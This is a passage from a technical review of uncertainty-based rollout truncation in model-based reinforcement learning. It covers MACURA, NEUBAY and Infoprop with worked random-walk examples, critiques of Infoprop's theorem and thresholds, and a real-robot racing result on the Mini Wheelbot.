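- With κ fixed at 150 or at 300, learning became unstable at different stages. The adaptive κ starts high, when rough data are good enough, and falls as the policy needs more precise data.

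Setting ξ too high led to model exploitation, as expected, but setting it too low also unexpectedly destabilised learning. The proposed explanation is that a strict rule leaves only a narrow set of imagined states, and the agent's value estimates overfit to them. MACURA replaces a whole schedule with the single parameter ξ, but ξ still needs tuning because a good value depends on the task. In the experiments, ξ was 0.3 on Walker2d and 30 on Hopper.

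### When stopping early is the mistake

MBPO, M2AC and MACURA all keep rollouts to 25 steps or fewer. NEUBAY, an algorithm by Ni and colleagues that learns from a fixed dataset, has no such cap. It measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the ensemble members' predicted means, computes it for every state-action pair in the dataset, and stops a rollout only when the disagreement exceeds the largest of these values. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts were at least 64 to 512 steps long, depending on the task.

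Ni and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, set so that 99.9%, 99% or 90% of the dataset's pairs fall below them. The scores are averages on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Benchmark | Maximum | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
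| AntMaze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

These thresholds are stricter than they look because the rule applies at every step. If a rollout passes through states like those in the dataset, a 90% threshold ends it after about ten steps on average and a 99% threshold after about 100. At 90%, the score fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

In these failures the agent's value estimates were far too high. When a rule cuts a rollout after H steps, the agent still needs a number for everything that would have followed, and it uses its own value estimate Q. Its training target is

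r(1) + γ r(2) + … + γ^(H−1) r(H) + γ^H Q(last state)

An agent chooses actions that it rates highly, so it tends to pick those it overrates. It could correct an estimate by trying the action in the environment and earning less than expected, but it can't do this with a fixed dataset. The error then spreads, because the value of each state depends on the value of the next. A longer rollout replaces more of the value estimate, Q, with imagined rewards. With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. Imagined rewards have errors too, but Ni and colleagues found them less biased than Q.

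MBPO's bound has no term for errors in the value estimates, so its argument for short rollouts covers only part of this trade-off. The omission is acceptable in MBPO because its agent keeps returning to the real environment. Most methods for fixed datasets also use short rollouts, but they penalize uncertain rewards, which keeps the value estimates down. NEUBAY has no penalty, so it relies on rollout length to limit value errors. The 200-step rollouts that did poorly on Hopper ran to a fixed length regardless of model disagreement, so they are weak evidence against long rollouts that stop when disagreement is high.

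NEUBAY's model has to be good enough to make such long rollouts possible. Ni and colleagues used 100 ensemble members, which gave an average D4RL locomotion score of 80.1, compared with 71.6 for 20 members and 65.9 for 5. Layer normalisation also helps by limiting how far the predicted state can move. The model multiplies a normalised feature vector by a weight matrix W to get the change in the state. A normalised vector with n entries always has length √n, so each step can change the state by at most √n times the size of W, and H steps can change it by at most H times that much. This limit doesn't make the predictions accurate. In a test on a HalfCheetah dataset, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps without layer normalisation. With it, they stayed bounded, and the ensemble's disagreement tracked the actual error well (rank correlation 0.80).

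NEUBAY is competitive with cautious methods but not better on average. The best cautious method scored 83.6 on D4RL locomotion. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of 18 datasets with poor or moderately varied data, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow data, where ensembles may represent the range of possible environments badly. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, but an engineer with only a fixed dataset can't do it.

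### Truncating while the model itself is learning

In these algorithms, the stopping rule filters the data used to train the policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) instead applies a stopping rule to the multi-step training of the dynamics model. When a model trains on its own 32-step predictions, much of its early training is spent on late steps, where the predictions are mostly accumulated error. Ending these rollouts early saves computation and removes a poor training signal.

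Their model, which has the same design as Li and colleagues' RWM-U, warms up with 50 iterations on single steps and 10 on full 32-step rollouts. The threshold is the typical variance of the five means at the second predicted step near the end of the warm-up. After that, each rollout runs for at least four steps and stops when the average variance over the batch reaches the threshold. As the model improves, the variance falls and the rollouts get longer without a schedule.

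The results below come from about 6 million simulated transitions of the ANYmal D robot, with three random seeds per method. Errors are in normalised units, and the last column is the number of training steps to convergence.

| Training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Fixed 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
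| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive rule needed 72% fewer rollout steps than fixed 32-step training and had a lower error at 160 steps. Most of the reduction in steps doesn't require an uncertainty estimate, since fixed 8-step training needs 66% fewer. The 8-step model is also the most accurate over 32 steps, but it does worst at long range, where the adaptive rule is more accurate. All three baselines have fixed horizons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the uncertainty signal from the effect of lengthening the rollouts over time.

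The rule's behavior also depends on the kind of uncertainty estimate. When Zymla and colleagues replaced the five heads with dropout at rates of 0.1 and 0.4, most rollouts ended at the four-step minimum. The rule became clearly active only at a rate of 0.8.

### Small errors that pass every test

All these rules test one step at a time. In the random walk, the five members disagree by the same amount at every state, so MACURA's u is always 0.078 and its threshold is 0.078 × ξ. Every rollout therefore runs to the cap if ξ is above 1, and otherwise none gets past its first step. NEUBAY's rule would never stop a rollout, even for the member that ends up 0.71 off after 100 steps, because the disagreement never exceeds the largest value in the data.

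With trained networks, the rules catch rollouts that leave the data, but they miss errors that build up in states the data covers. For example, when a robot walks on a flat floor, its next movement doesn't depend on its position. The model can misjudge each step by a few millimetres until the robot's predicted position is far from its real one, while the ensemble members agree throughout.

How much this matters depends on what the rollout is for. An agent that trains on separate transitions is harmed mainly by seeing some states too often and others too rarely. A planner that must keep a robot away from a wall needs the predicted position itself to be accurate. NEUBAY is partly protected because its policy learns to cope with each ensemble member's persistent errors. This protection doesn't cover errors that no member has.

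MACURA's ten-step cap limits total error by keeping every rollout short, even those that could safely continue. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore combine the one-step threshold with a limit on the uncertainty summed along the rollout, which they compute with Infoprop.

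## Infoprop: separating model error from process noise

Infoprop (Frauenknecht et al., ICLR 2025) generates rollouts from a model that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. In TS1 rollouts, disagreement between ensemble members spreads out the imagined states as if it were process noise. Infoprop removes this extra spread, tracks the model error separately as a running total in bits, and ends the rollout when the total gets too high.

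The method works with any model that can give several plausible predictions for one input, such as a network with dropout. The formulas below assume a probabilistic ensemble with E members and, for brevity, a single state variable.

### The model's prediction as a noisy signal

Suppose the agent takes an action and the process noise, say a gust of wind, happens to have a particular value. The environment then moves to some next state s′. A TS1 rollout picks a random ensemble member and uses its prediction x instead. Frauenknecht and colleagues write the relation between the two as

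x = s′ + model error

where x and s′ contain the same gust, so they differ only because the model is wrong. This has the form of a standard problem in communication engineering, in which a receiver gets a distorted version of a signal and has to estimate the original. Here the environment's next state is the signal and the model error is the noise.

The model error could have any distribution. Frauenknecht and colleagues keep only its mean and variance, treat it as Gaussian, and take it to be independent of the process noise. They also confine rollouts to a region where the model is accurate enough, and make two assumptions there:

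- No ensemble member underestimates the process noise. Each predicted variance is at least as large as the true one.
- The model has no bias. Its predictions, averaged over members and noise, equal the average next state of the environment.

The model error has a mean of zero by the second assumption. To recover s′ from x, the algorithm still needs the distribution of s′ and the variance of the error, and it estimates both from the ensemble.

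### Fusing the members

Each of the E ensemble members predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat these predictions as noisy observations of one true distribution and combine them into a single Gaussian, the fused distribution.

If five thermometers have independent errors, each with variance σ², their best joint estimate of the temperature has variance σ²/5, because the precisions (inverse variances) add up. This rule doesn't suit an ensemble because its members train on largely the same data, so their errors are correlated to an unknown degree. Adding the precisions would count the same evidence several times.

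Covariance intersection, another method from Julier and Uhlmann, averages the precisions instead. With equal weights for all members, the fused variance V and the fused mean m are

1/V = (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_E²) / E

m = V × (μ₁/σ₁² + … + μ_E/σ_E²) / E

Under the first assumption, every σ² is at least the true noise variance. Every precision is then at most the true precision, and so is their average. The resulting variance is therefore also at least the true noise variance, however correlated the inputs are.

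Averaging also means that V does not shrink as the ensemble grows. If every member predicts a variance of 0.0001, V is 0.0001 whether there are five members or a hundred. Adding the precisions would give 0.00002 for five members and 0.000001 for a hundred, and rollouts of the random walk would end with a spread of 0.045 or 0.01 instead of 0.10. A more basic reason to keep V constant, which the paper doesn't give, is that a member's variance describes randomness in the environment, which is the same however many networks predict it. Using more thermometers, by contrast, does reduce the variance of a temperature estimate, because that variance comes from the thermometers' own errors.

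For two members, the fused distribution is the same in-between Gaussian that MACURA uses to measure disagreement. In the earlier example, A predicts a mean of 1.0 and B predicts 1.4. The fused mean is 1.13, which is closer to A's mean because A predicts less noise.

The formula for V gives a lot of influence to any member that predicts very little noise. Suppose four members predict a variance of 0.0001 and the fifth predicts 0.000001. Then V is 0.0000048, about a twentieth of the variance the other four predict, and the fifth member's mean has a weight of 96% in m. The first assumption rules this out, but the fusion step doesn't check for it.

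The epistemic variance Q is the average squared distance of the members' means from the fused mean:

Q = ((μ₁ − m)² + … + (μ_E − m)²) / E

In the two-member example, Q is 0.044. With several state variables, V and Q become matrices. Frauenknecht and colleagues ignore correlations between variables in their implementation, so they apply these formulas to each variable separately.

### From a model sample to the next state

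Infoprop first draws a sample x from the model and then estimates which state the environment would have reached with the same process noise. It does not draw the next state directly from the fused distribution because, as Frauenknecht and colleagues note in their 2026 overview, this would approximate the environment well but would not indicate how far to trust the result.

Without x, the estimate of s′ is a Gaussian with mean m and variance V. The sample x is a measurement of s′ with error variance Q. The Kalman update, the standard rule for combining a Gaussian estimate with a noisy measurement, gives

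K = V / (V + Q)

mean of s′ given x = m + K (x − m)

remaining variance R = (1 − K) V

The gain K is the share of the total variance that comes from process noise. A sample deviates from m because of both process noise and model error. The update keeps the fraction K of the deviation as process noise and discards the rest. The remaining variance R is the uncertainty about s′ once x is known. The formula for R is equivalent to 1/R = 1/V + 1/Q, so R is smaller than both V and Q.

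If the members agree perfectly, K is 1 and R is 0, so the sample determines the environment's state exactly. If they disagree strongly, K is close to 0, the sample contains almost no information about s′, and R is close to V.

The rollout continues from a random draw from the Gaussian with this mean and variance R. Frauenknecht and colleagues call it the Infoprop state.

The last quantity is the entropy of this Gaussian, which expresses the remaining uncertainty in bits. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin down a value. For a continuous quantity this number would be infinite, so the method divides the range of the state variable into bins of width Δ and counts the questions needed to find the right bin:

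H = ½ log₂(2πe R) − log₂ Δ

Here e is Euler's number, and 2πe is about 17.08. The entropy rises by one bit each time the remaining standard deviation doubles or the bin width halves. With several variables, the determinant of the matrix R replaces the single variance, and each variable has its own bin width.

### One step of the random walk

In the random walk, all five members predict a noise variance of 0.0001, so V = 0.0001. Their drifts are evenly spaced around zero, so the fused mean is the current state, and Q = 0.000025. This gives

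K = 0.0001 / 0.000125 = 0.8

R = 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002

which is a standard deviation of 0.0045. Suppose the rollout is at 0, and the algorithm draws the member with a drift of 0.0071 and a noise value of 0.01. The model sample is then 0.0171. The update keeps 80% of it, which is 0.0137, and treats the other 0.0034 as model error. The next state is a random draw around 0.0137 with a standard deviation of 0.0045.

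With bins of 0.001, a width chosen for this example, the entropy is

H = ½ log₂(17.08 × 0.00002) + 9.97 = 4.2 bits

That is the uncertainty of a choice between 18 or 19 equally likely bins.

Across all possible samples, the next state has variance K²(V + Q) + R = 0.64 × 0.000125 + 0.00002 = 0.0001, which equals the process noise variance. After 100 steps the variance is 0.01 and the spread is 0.10, the same as in the real system. TS1 gives a spread of 0.11, which is only slightly larger because the ensemble members disagree little here. When stronger disagreement widens TS1 rollouts to 0.22, Infoprop rollouts stay at 0.10. Infoprop rollouts should therefore also enter regions with little data less often.

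### The algorithm and its stopping tests

A rollout starts from a state in the recorded data with a running total of zero bits. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The policy chooses an action.
2. All E members predict a mean and a variance for the next state.
3. The algorithm computes the fused mean m, the fused variance V and the epistemic variance Q.
4. It picks one member at random and draws a sample x from that member's Gaussian.
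5. It computes K, the mean of s′ given x, the remaining variance R and the entropy H.
6. If H is above a threshold λ₁, the rollout ends.
7. If the running total including H is above a second threshold λ₂, the rollout ends.
8. Otherwise it draws the next state, adds H to the total and returns to the first step, up to a maximum number of steps.

The rollout ends before the algorithm draws a new state, so a transition that fails either test never enters the training data.

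The single-step test defines the region where the two assumptions are supposed to hold. This region serves the same purpose as MACURA's trusted region, but uses H instead of the disagreement u. The accumulated test stops rollouts that stay inside the region but collect many small errors. In the random walk, H is 4.2 bits at every step, so the accumulated test acts as a length limit. With λ₂ = 100 bits, every rollout ends after 23 steps. When disagreement varies between states, rollouts through familiar states run longer than those through less familiar ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues derive both thresholds from the entropies of the model's predictions on recorded data.

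The two tests can also have different consequences for an agent. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use Infoprop rollouts to train a safety filter, which corrects dangerous actions before a robot carries them out. If a rollout fails the single-step test, they treat this like a crash and give the filter a large penalty, so it learns to keep the robot in states that the model predicts well. If a rollout fails only the accumulated test, it ends without a penalty, because the failure means that the rollout has become too long to be reliable, not that the last action was bad.

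### What Theorem 1 proves

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, has two parts:

- The Infoprop state has the same distribution as a draw from the fused distribution.
- The entropies H along a rollout add up to the information loss, which is the entropy that remains about the environment's whole trajectory once all model samples are known.

The first part holds because, for each x, the Infoprop state has the distribution of s′ given x. Averaging over x therefore gives the marginal distribution of s′, which is the fused distribution. The variance calculation for the random walk is a special case.

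The model sample isn't necessary, although Frauenknecht and colleagues don't mention this. The formulas for R and H don't contain x, so an implementation could draw the next state directly from the fused distribution and compute H from V and Q. The rollouts would have the same distribution and stop at the same states. The sample only helps explain what H means, which is how well one could reconstruct the environment's state from the model's output.

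The first part compares Infoprop with the fused distribution, not the environment. The fused distribution matches the environment only if its mean and variance are both correct. The assumptions don't guarantee this, because the first one allows V to be too large. If every member predicts a noise variance of 0.00015 in the random walk, both assumptions hold, but the rollouts end with a spread of 0.12 instead of 0.10. The fused distribution is also always a single Gaussian, so, like moment matching, it merges two separate clusters of possible next states into one.

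### Differences between the proof and the algorithm

The proof assumes that x comes from one Gaussian with mean m and variance V + Q. The algorithm instead picks an ensemble member at random, so x comes from a mixture of E Gaussians. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe this mixture in their 2026 overview, but they don't work out its effect on the theorem.

In the two-member example, the mixture has mean 1.2 and variance 0.10, while the Gaussian in the proof has mean 1.13 and variance 0.098. After the Kalman update, the next state has mean 1.17 and variance 0.054, compared with 1.13 and 0.053 for the fused distribution. The variances nearly match, but the means differ by 0.036, or 16% of a standard deviation. This difference could add up over many steps if the noisier members always err in the same direction. The shifted mean isn't necessarily worse, since the plain average of 1.2 could be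 closer to the truth than the fused mean.

If all members predict the same noise variance, the mean and variance match exactly and only the shape differs. With five members, this difference stays small because the update moves the centre of every member's Gaussian to within one noise standard deviation of the fused mean, however far apart the members were. Drawing directly from the fused distribution would remove the discrepancy.

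The second part of the theorem gives only an upper bound. At each step, the proof drops all later model samples on the grounds that the future can't influence the past. But the next sample starts from the current state, so it contains information about that state. Including the later samples lowers the entropy in the random walk from 4.21 to 4.10 bits per step. The sum is therefore about 3% too high, which only makes the accumulated test slightly stricter.

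### How the entropy responds to disagreement

The entropy H, which is meant to measure model error, doesn't rise in proportion to the disagreement. R is always smaller than V, so H can't exceed the entropy of the process noise. The table shows this for the random walk, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and bins of 0.001.

| Standard deviation of the members' means | Gain K | Remaining variance R | Entropy H (bits) |
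|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00000001 | −1.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00000099 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.00002 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.4 |

Once the members' disagreement is as large as the noise, H can rise by only another half a bit, even if their predictions become a hundred times further apart. Frauenknecht and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it matters when the noise differs between states.

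Suppose the noise and the disagreement both have a standard deviation of 0.02 in another part of the environment, so H is 5.9 bits. If λ₁ is high enough to let rollouts pass through that part, it can never stop a rollout where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, no matter how much the members disagree.

In practice, the predicted variances often change along with the disagreement. If they grow in unfamiliar states, so do V and the limit on H. But Chua and colleagues found that a network's variance can also collapse outside its training data. V is at most E times the smallest predicted variance, so one overconfident member out of five is enough to keep H low where the others disagree strongly.

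In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) use the gain K as their measure of certainty. They average it over the state variables and trust the model where the average exceeds a threshold. K is always between 0 and 1, which they say makes the threshold easy to tune. This measure also handles the example above correctly, since K is 0.5 in the noisier part and close to 0 where the members' disagreement is far larger than the noise.

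K has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the ratio of disagreement to noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00001 and the members' means differ by about 0.0001, K is 0.01, even though an error that small would be harmless for most purposes. In an almost deterministic environment, a rule based on K alone could reject very good predictions, whereas the entropy would correctly be low.

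### Accurate models and the bin width

Frauenknecht and colleagues write that H is zero for a perfect model, since the sample then determines the environment's state exactly, but their formula gives minus infinity (first row of the table). The formula approximates the entropy of a binned variable, which can never be negative. The approximation works only when the bins are narrow compared with the remaining standard deviation, and the formula gives negative values once that standard deviation falls below about a quarter of the bin width.

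The single-step test still works, since a negative H is below any sensible threshold. The accumulated test is affected more, because a negative H lowers the running total. In the random walk, three steps with a disagreement of 0.0001 would nearly cancel one step with a disagreement of 0.005. Information that has actually been lost can't be recovered this way. Setting negative entropies to zero or choosing narrow enough bins would keep the total from falling.

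The bin width also affects how long rollouts last. Halving it adds one bit to the entropy of every step. This doesn't affect the single-step test if λ₁ is computed from entropies with the same bins, because both sides rise by one bit. But the running total rises by one bit per step, which adds 10 bits over a 10-step rollout and 100 bits over a 100-step rollout, and a fixed λ₂ can't offset both increases. With narrower bins, the total depends more on the number of steps and less on the model's accuracy at each step.

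### How well the assumptions hold

Frauenknecht and colleagues cite as evidence for both assumptions their random walk experiment, which compared 1,000 rollouts of the real system with 1,000 Infoprop rollouts. The Infoprop rollouts spread slightly more than the real ones, as expected under the first assumption, and showed no substantial bias.

The paper's random walk is a weak test of the process noise estimate because its actions are also random. Given the reported action distribution, the actions cause at least 99% of the variance after 100 steps, so the model could misjudge the process noise considerably without a visible effect. The experiment is better evidence that Infoprop removes model error, since TS1 rollouts from the same ensemble spread far too widely.

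In their paper on safety filters, Frauenknecht and colleagues write that the first assumption can be enforced by initialising the networks with suitable variances. This probably works because a network that starts with a high variance lowers it only where the data support a lower one. They write that the second assumption typically holds if the networks have enough capacity.

Enough capacity prevents the bias of a network too simple for the system, but not the bias that comes from limited data. If the random walk's five drifts are random draws instead of evenly spaced values, the fused mean drifts just as the averaged prediction in RWM-U does. After 100 steps, the centre of the rollouts is typically 0.22 from the truth, more than twice their spread. The fused drift is about half that of a typical single member, but it repeats at every step.

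Eisele and colleagues measured the one-step error directly on a simulated cart-pole. They tested the models from the first five rounds of a training run on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 random actions in each state. For each state-action pair, they compared the model's mean prediction with the true next state. Every pair that passed the single-step test had an error below 0.01. The region with errors this small grew as the agent collected more data. It was considerably larger than the region that passed, so the test was conservative.

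This supports the idea that low entropy identifies accurate predictions, at least on a small system, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors average out over a rollout. An error just under 0.01 that always had the same sign could shift the predicted cart position by almost 1 after 100 steps, on a track that ends 4.8 from the centre. Disagreement can't reveal such an error if all members share it.

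### What the spread no longer shows

In TS-infinity rollouts, disagreement between ensemble members shows up in the states. Infoprop removes it from the states by design, so the spread of its rollouts depends only on the estimated process noise. Model error appears only in the entropy total.

In the random walk with a wall at 0.3, about 0.1% of Infoprop rollouts end beyond the wall when the drifts are evenly spaced, which matches the real system. If the drifts are drawn at random, their average might be 0.0022 to the right, and then 22% of Infoprop rollouts end beyond the wall, while practically none do if the average is 0.0022 to the left. In both cases the rollouts have a spread of 0.10, so their positions don't show that their centre could be wrong by 0.22. With TS-infinity, 34% of rollouts end beyond the wall, which at least reflects this uncertainty.

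The entropy total can't replace this information. It sums the ambiguity of each step, taking the current state as known, so it doesn't depend on whether errors repeat or whether the dynamics later shrink or amplify them. With evenly spaced drifts, the total is about 421 bits after 100 steps, and it would be the same if the members' errors changed sign at random from step to step and mostly cancelled.

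The total also measures the error of a single random member, although the rollout follows the fused mean. If the members' errors are independent, the fused mean of a hundred members is much more accurate than that of five, but Q and H hardly change.

This trade-off is reasonable for a Dyna-style agent, but a planner or safety filter needs a forecast that also covers model error. For example, Frauenknecht and colleagues' safety filter predicts a region around the planned trajectory that should contain every state the real system could reach. The region's size depends on the fused variance V, plus a margin for approximations in the calculation. The filter accounts for model error only by requiring K to stay above its threshold throughout the region. Their proof that the region is large enough therefore relies on the model being unbiased there, so it would not apply to the random walk with randomly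 drawn drifts.

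## How Infoprop performed, in simulation and on hardware

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop in a complete learning agent, Infoprop-Dyna, which is MBPO with a different way of generating rollouts. It builds on the code of their earlier algorithm, MACURA. Every 250 real steps, the agent retrains the ensemble on all recorded transitions. It then starts 100,000 rollouts from randomly chosen recorded states, the same rate as MBPO's 400 per real step, and stores the imagined transitions in a second buffer. SAC trains on both buffers with 10 updates per real step (20 on Ant), compared with MBPO's 20 to 40. The agent adds pink noise to its actions for exploration, as MACURA does.

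### Thresholds from recorded data

Infoprop needs one limit for the entropy H of a single step (λ₁) and another for the running total (λ₂). Some state variables are much easier to predict than others, so Infoprop-Dyna sets both limits separately for each variable. After every retraining, it does the following:

1. It predicts one step ahead from every recorded state and action, and computes H for each variable.
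2. It sets λ₁ to the 0.99 quantile of these entropies, the value that 99% of them do not exceed.
3. It sets λ₂ to 100 times the 0.01 quantile, the value that only the most certain 1% of predictions stay below.

A rollout ends as soon as any variable exceeds either limit. The total budget λ₂ equals the information lost over 100 exceptionally good steps. For example, if the 0.01 quantile for some variable is 2 bits, its budget is 200 bits, and a rollout that loses 5 bits per step ends after 40 steps.

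Frauenknecht and colleagues used the values 0.99, 0.01 and 100 on all tasks without tuning them. This is an advantage over MACURA, whose threshold factor needs tuning for each task. However, they chose network sizes and learning rates for each task.

The budget also depends on the bin width. With bins half as wide, the budget in the example becomes 300 bits, each step uses 6, and the rollout lasts 50 steps. With bins about a thousand times narrower, it lasts 80. If the bins are so wide that the most certain 1% of predictions have negative entropy, λ₂ is negative too, and practically every rollout ends at its first step. The paper's table of rollout settings lists the quantiles and the factor of 100 but not the bin widths.

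The same quantile can also be stricter for robots with more joints, because they have more state variables and a rollout ends when any one of them exceeds its limit. In familiar states, each variable exceeds its one-step limit 1% of the time. Hopper has 11 state variables, so the probability that a step ends the rollout is between 1%, if all the variables fail together, and 11%, if no two ever do. The average rollout length is therefore between 8 and 99 steps. The usual Ant task has 27 variables, so its average could be below 3 steps.

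### How closely the rollouts matched the real system

The model in the random-walk comparison was very weak. Each of its five networks had one hidden layer of two units and was trained for only four epochs. Infoprop's rollouts still stayed close to the real system, unlike TS1's.

In a harder test, the researchers trained an Infoprop-Dyna agent on Hopper for 120,000 real steps, then ran the learned model from recorded states. They first compared TS1 and Infoprop over 20-step rollouts. Infoprop's rollouts were much closer to the real distribution in the eleventh state variable, the only one plotted. Neither method used a stopping rule, so the difference must come from how they generate the next state.

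The second comparison used each algorithm's own stopping rule. MBPO ran for 11 steps, although its published schedule would give 15 at this stage, and the states in its rollouts were widely spread. MACURA, capped at ten steps, did better. Infoprop-Dyna ran for up to 100 steps and remained consistent with the real data. When all three could run for 100 steps, MBPO's rollouts spread very widely. MACURA's rollouts were good at first but became inconsistent with the real data over long horizons, and only Infoprop-Dyna's stayed consistent.

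This last result reflects both the smaller spread Infoprop adds at each step and its accumulated test, which removes rollouts that have lost too much information. The rollouts that reach step 80 are the ones where the model's uncertainty stayed low throughout, so they would look better than average under any method of generating states. Only the 20-step comparison separates the two effects.

The Hopper experiment also can't show whether Infoprop distinguishes model error from process noise, because the MuJoCo simulator is deterministic. Any noise the networks predict there comes from an imperfect fit. Of the paper's experiments, only the random walk has process noise, and there the random actions cause nearly all of the movement.

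For a third comparison, Frauenknecht and colleagues examined the agent's training data by plotting histograms of the same Hopper variable in the real and imagined buffers over the course of training. Infoprop-Dyna's imagined data closely followed the real data, while MBPO's and MACURA's contained severe outliers.

The stopping rule accounts for part of this similarity, because it keeps rollouts in states like the recorded ones. Even a perfect model would produce somewhat different histograms, because the real buffer contains data from all earlier policies and the imagined one mostly reflects recent policies. The outliers are stronger evidence, because states far from anything the robot has visited are more likely to be model errors.

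Frauenknecht and colleagues judged consistency from plots of one or two state variables per task. They did not compute a distance between the real and imagined distributions or measure coverage, the share of true outcomes inside a stated interval. They also did not check whether rollouts with higher total entropy ended further from the truth, although the accumulated test relies on this.

### Learning curves

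The main benchmark covered HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, with five random seeds per task. Infoprop-Dyna matched or beat MACURA. It learned faster than MBPO and reached clearly higher final returns. It also consistently beat SAC while using a fraction of the real experience. Its average rollouts were substantially longer than those of the earlier methods on every task except Ant. The paper reports returns and rollout lengths only as curves.

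Frauenknecht and colleagues ran only Infoprop-Dyna and took the curves for the other three methods from their MACURA paper. MBPO explored without pink noise in those runs, so some of Infoprop-Dyna's lead over MBPO may come from the difference in exploration.

The comparison with MACURA is fairer because both methods use pink noise. But Infoprop-Dyna differs from MACURA in how it generates states, its stopping rule and its maximum rollout length, and the learning curves don't show which difference helped. Testing an agent with Infoprop's stopping rule and TS1 sampling would have separated the effect of state generation from that of the stopping rule. It would also have shown whether the better match between imagined and real data improves the policy, which the paper's other experiments put in doubt.

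### When cleaner data made learning less stable

Infoprop-Dyna had problems on the two most complex robots. On Ant, the average rollout became shorter during training, although more data should make the model more certain. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that the cause is primacy bias, in which a network fits its first data too closely and then generalises poorly to later data.

The thresholds could make this worse because the agent computes them on the same transitions that the ensemble trained on. If the networks overfit, their predictions agree closely on those transitions, which lowers both thresholds. Their predictions still disagree in new states, so rollouts end earlier. Computing the thresholds on held-out transitions would show how much this matters. The paper does not test either explanation.

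On Humanoid, Infoprop's performance became unstable towards the end of training. Each drop coincided with a peak in the loss of the critic, the network that estimates the value of the agent's actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues had limited the agent to 10 updates per real step, which made it learn more slowly than MACURA. With more updates, the instabilities appeared earlier.

They then varied the quantile that sets the one-step limit on Hopper. A lower quantile makes the limit stricter, so the remaining data are more accurate. The middle column is derived from Hopper's 11 state variables.

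| Quantile | Chance that a familiar step ends the rollout | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3% to 33% | Unstable throughout |
| 0.99 (standard) | 1% to 11% | Less stable than with 0.9999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% to 0.11% | Most stable |

The agent learned worst from the most accurate data. When Frauenknecht and colleagues added layer normalisation to the critic and the policy, learning was stable even with the 0.97 quantile.

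They attribute the instability mainly to the critic. It may overfit, matching its training data so closely that its values elsewhere are wrong. It may also lose plasticity, becoming less able to learn from new data after many updates. Model-free agents have the same problems when they make many updates per real step.

The evidence supports part of this explanation. On Humanoid, the model-generated data stayed consistent with the real data in the one variable plotted, and rollouts became shorter when the critic's loss peaked. On Hopper, changing only the agent removed the instability. Both results suggest the problem lies in the agent rather than the model.

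The results with layer normalisation don't show whether the agent's problem is overfitting or lost plasticity, because layer normalisation would also help if the critic overrated actions missing from its data. Frauenknecht and colleagues did not measure either problem directly, and they tested layer normalisation on Hopper, not on Humanoid, where the failure was worst.

It is also unclear whether higher accuracy itself caused the harm. A stricter quantile shortens the rollouts, so the agent gets fewer transitions from a narrower set of states. The same explanation was proposed for MACURA's instability under a strict threshold. The extra noise in less accurate data may also act as a regulariser, as Becker and Neumann suggested for latent-state models. Running the three quantiles with equal amounts of data would separate the effect of accuracy from that of quantity.

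*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, by another group, also found that better rollouts need not give better policies. Policies trained in the more accurate adaptive-horizon model did not clearly differ from those trained in the fixed-horizon model.

Frauenknecht and colleagues note that long rollouts can quickly change the contents of the imagined buffer, especially early in training. This can cause problems because value-learning methods are known to perform poorly when their data keep changing.

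### Racing a one-wheeled robot

All of these tests took place in simulation. Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), from the same institute at RWTH Aachen, were the first to use Infoprop-Dyna on a real robot. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, they trained the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that balances on its wheel, to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible. The robot cannot steer directly, so it turns by using gyroscopic effects or by leaning. How well this works depends strongly on the contact between wheel and ground, which is hard to simulate accurately.

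The policy receives the robot's estimated physical state and the positions of the next 30 points on the track, and it sets the motor torques directly. The ensemble only predicts the physical state, because the program can calculate the relative position of the track exactly. The robot estimates its state from onboard sensors and does not observe it fully, so the model also receives a short history of estimates and motor commands. The model learns the behaviour of both the robot and its state estimator.

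After each round of driving, a laptop sent the new data to a computing cluster, which retrained the model and ran many rollouts in parallel. With this setup, training took about as long as collecting the data, whereas it took up most of the time in the original benchmarks. The process did not use a physics simulator.

A person collected the first minute of data by driving the robot around the track with a joystick and an existing controller. The policy then took over. It learned to take corners within the first five minutes of real experience and completed its first lap after six. After seven to eight minutes it completed several laps, though it still wobbled in tight bends. It reached its best performance after 11 minutes.

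| | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller, steered by joystick | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Learned policy after 11 minutes | 0.50 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

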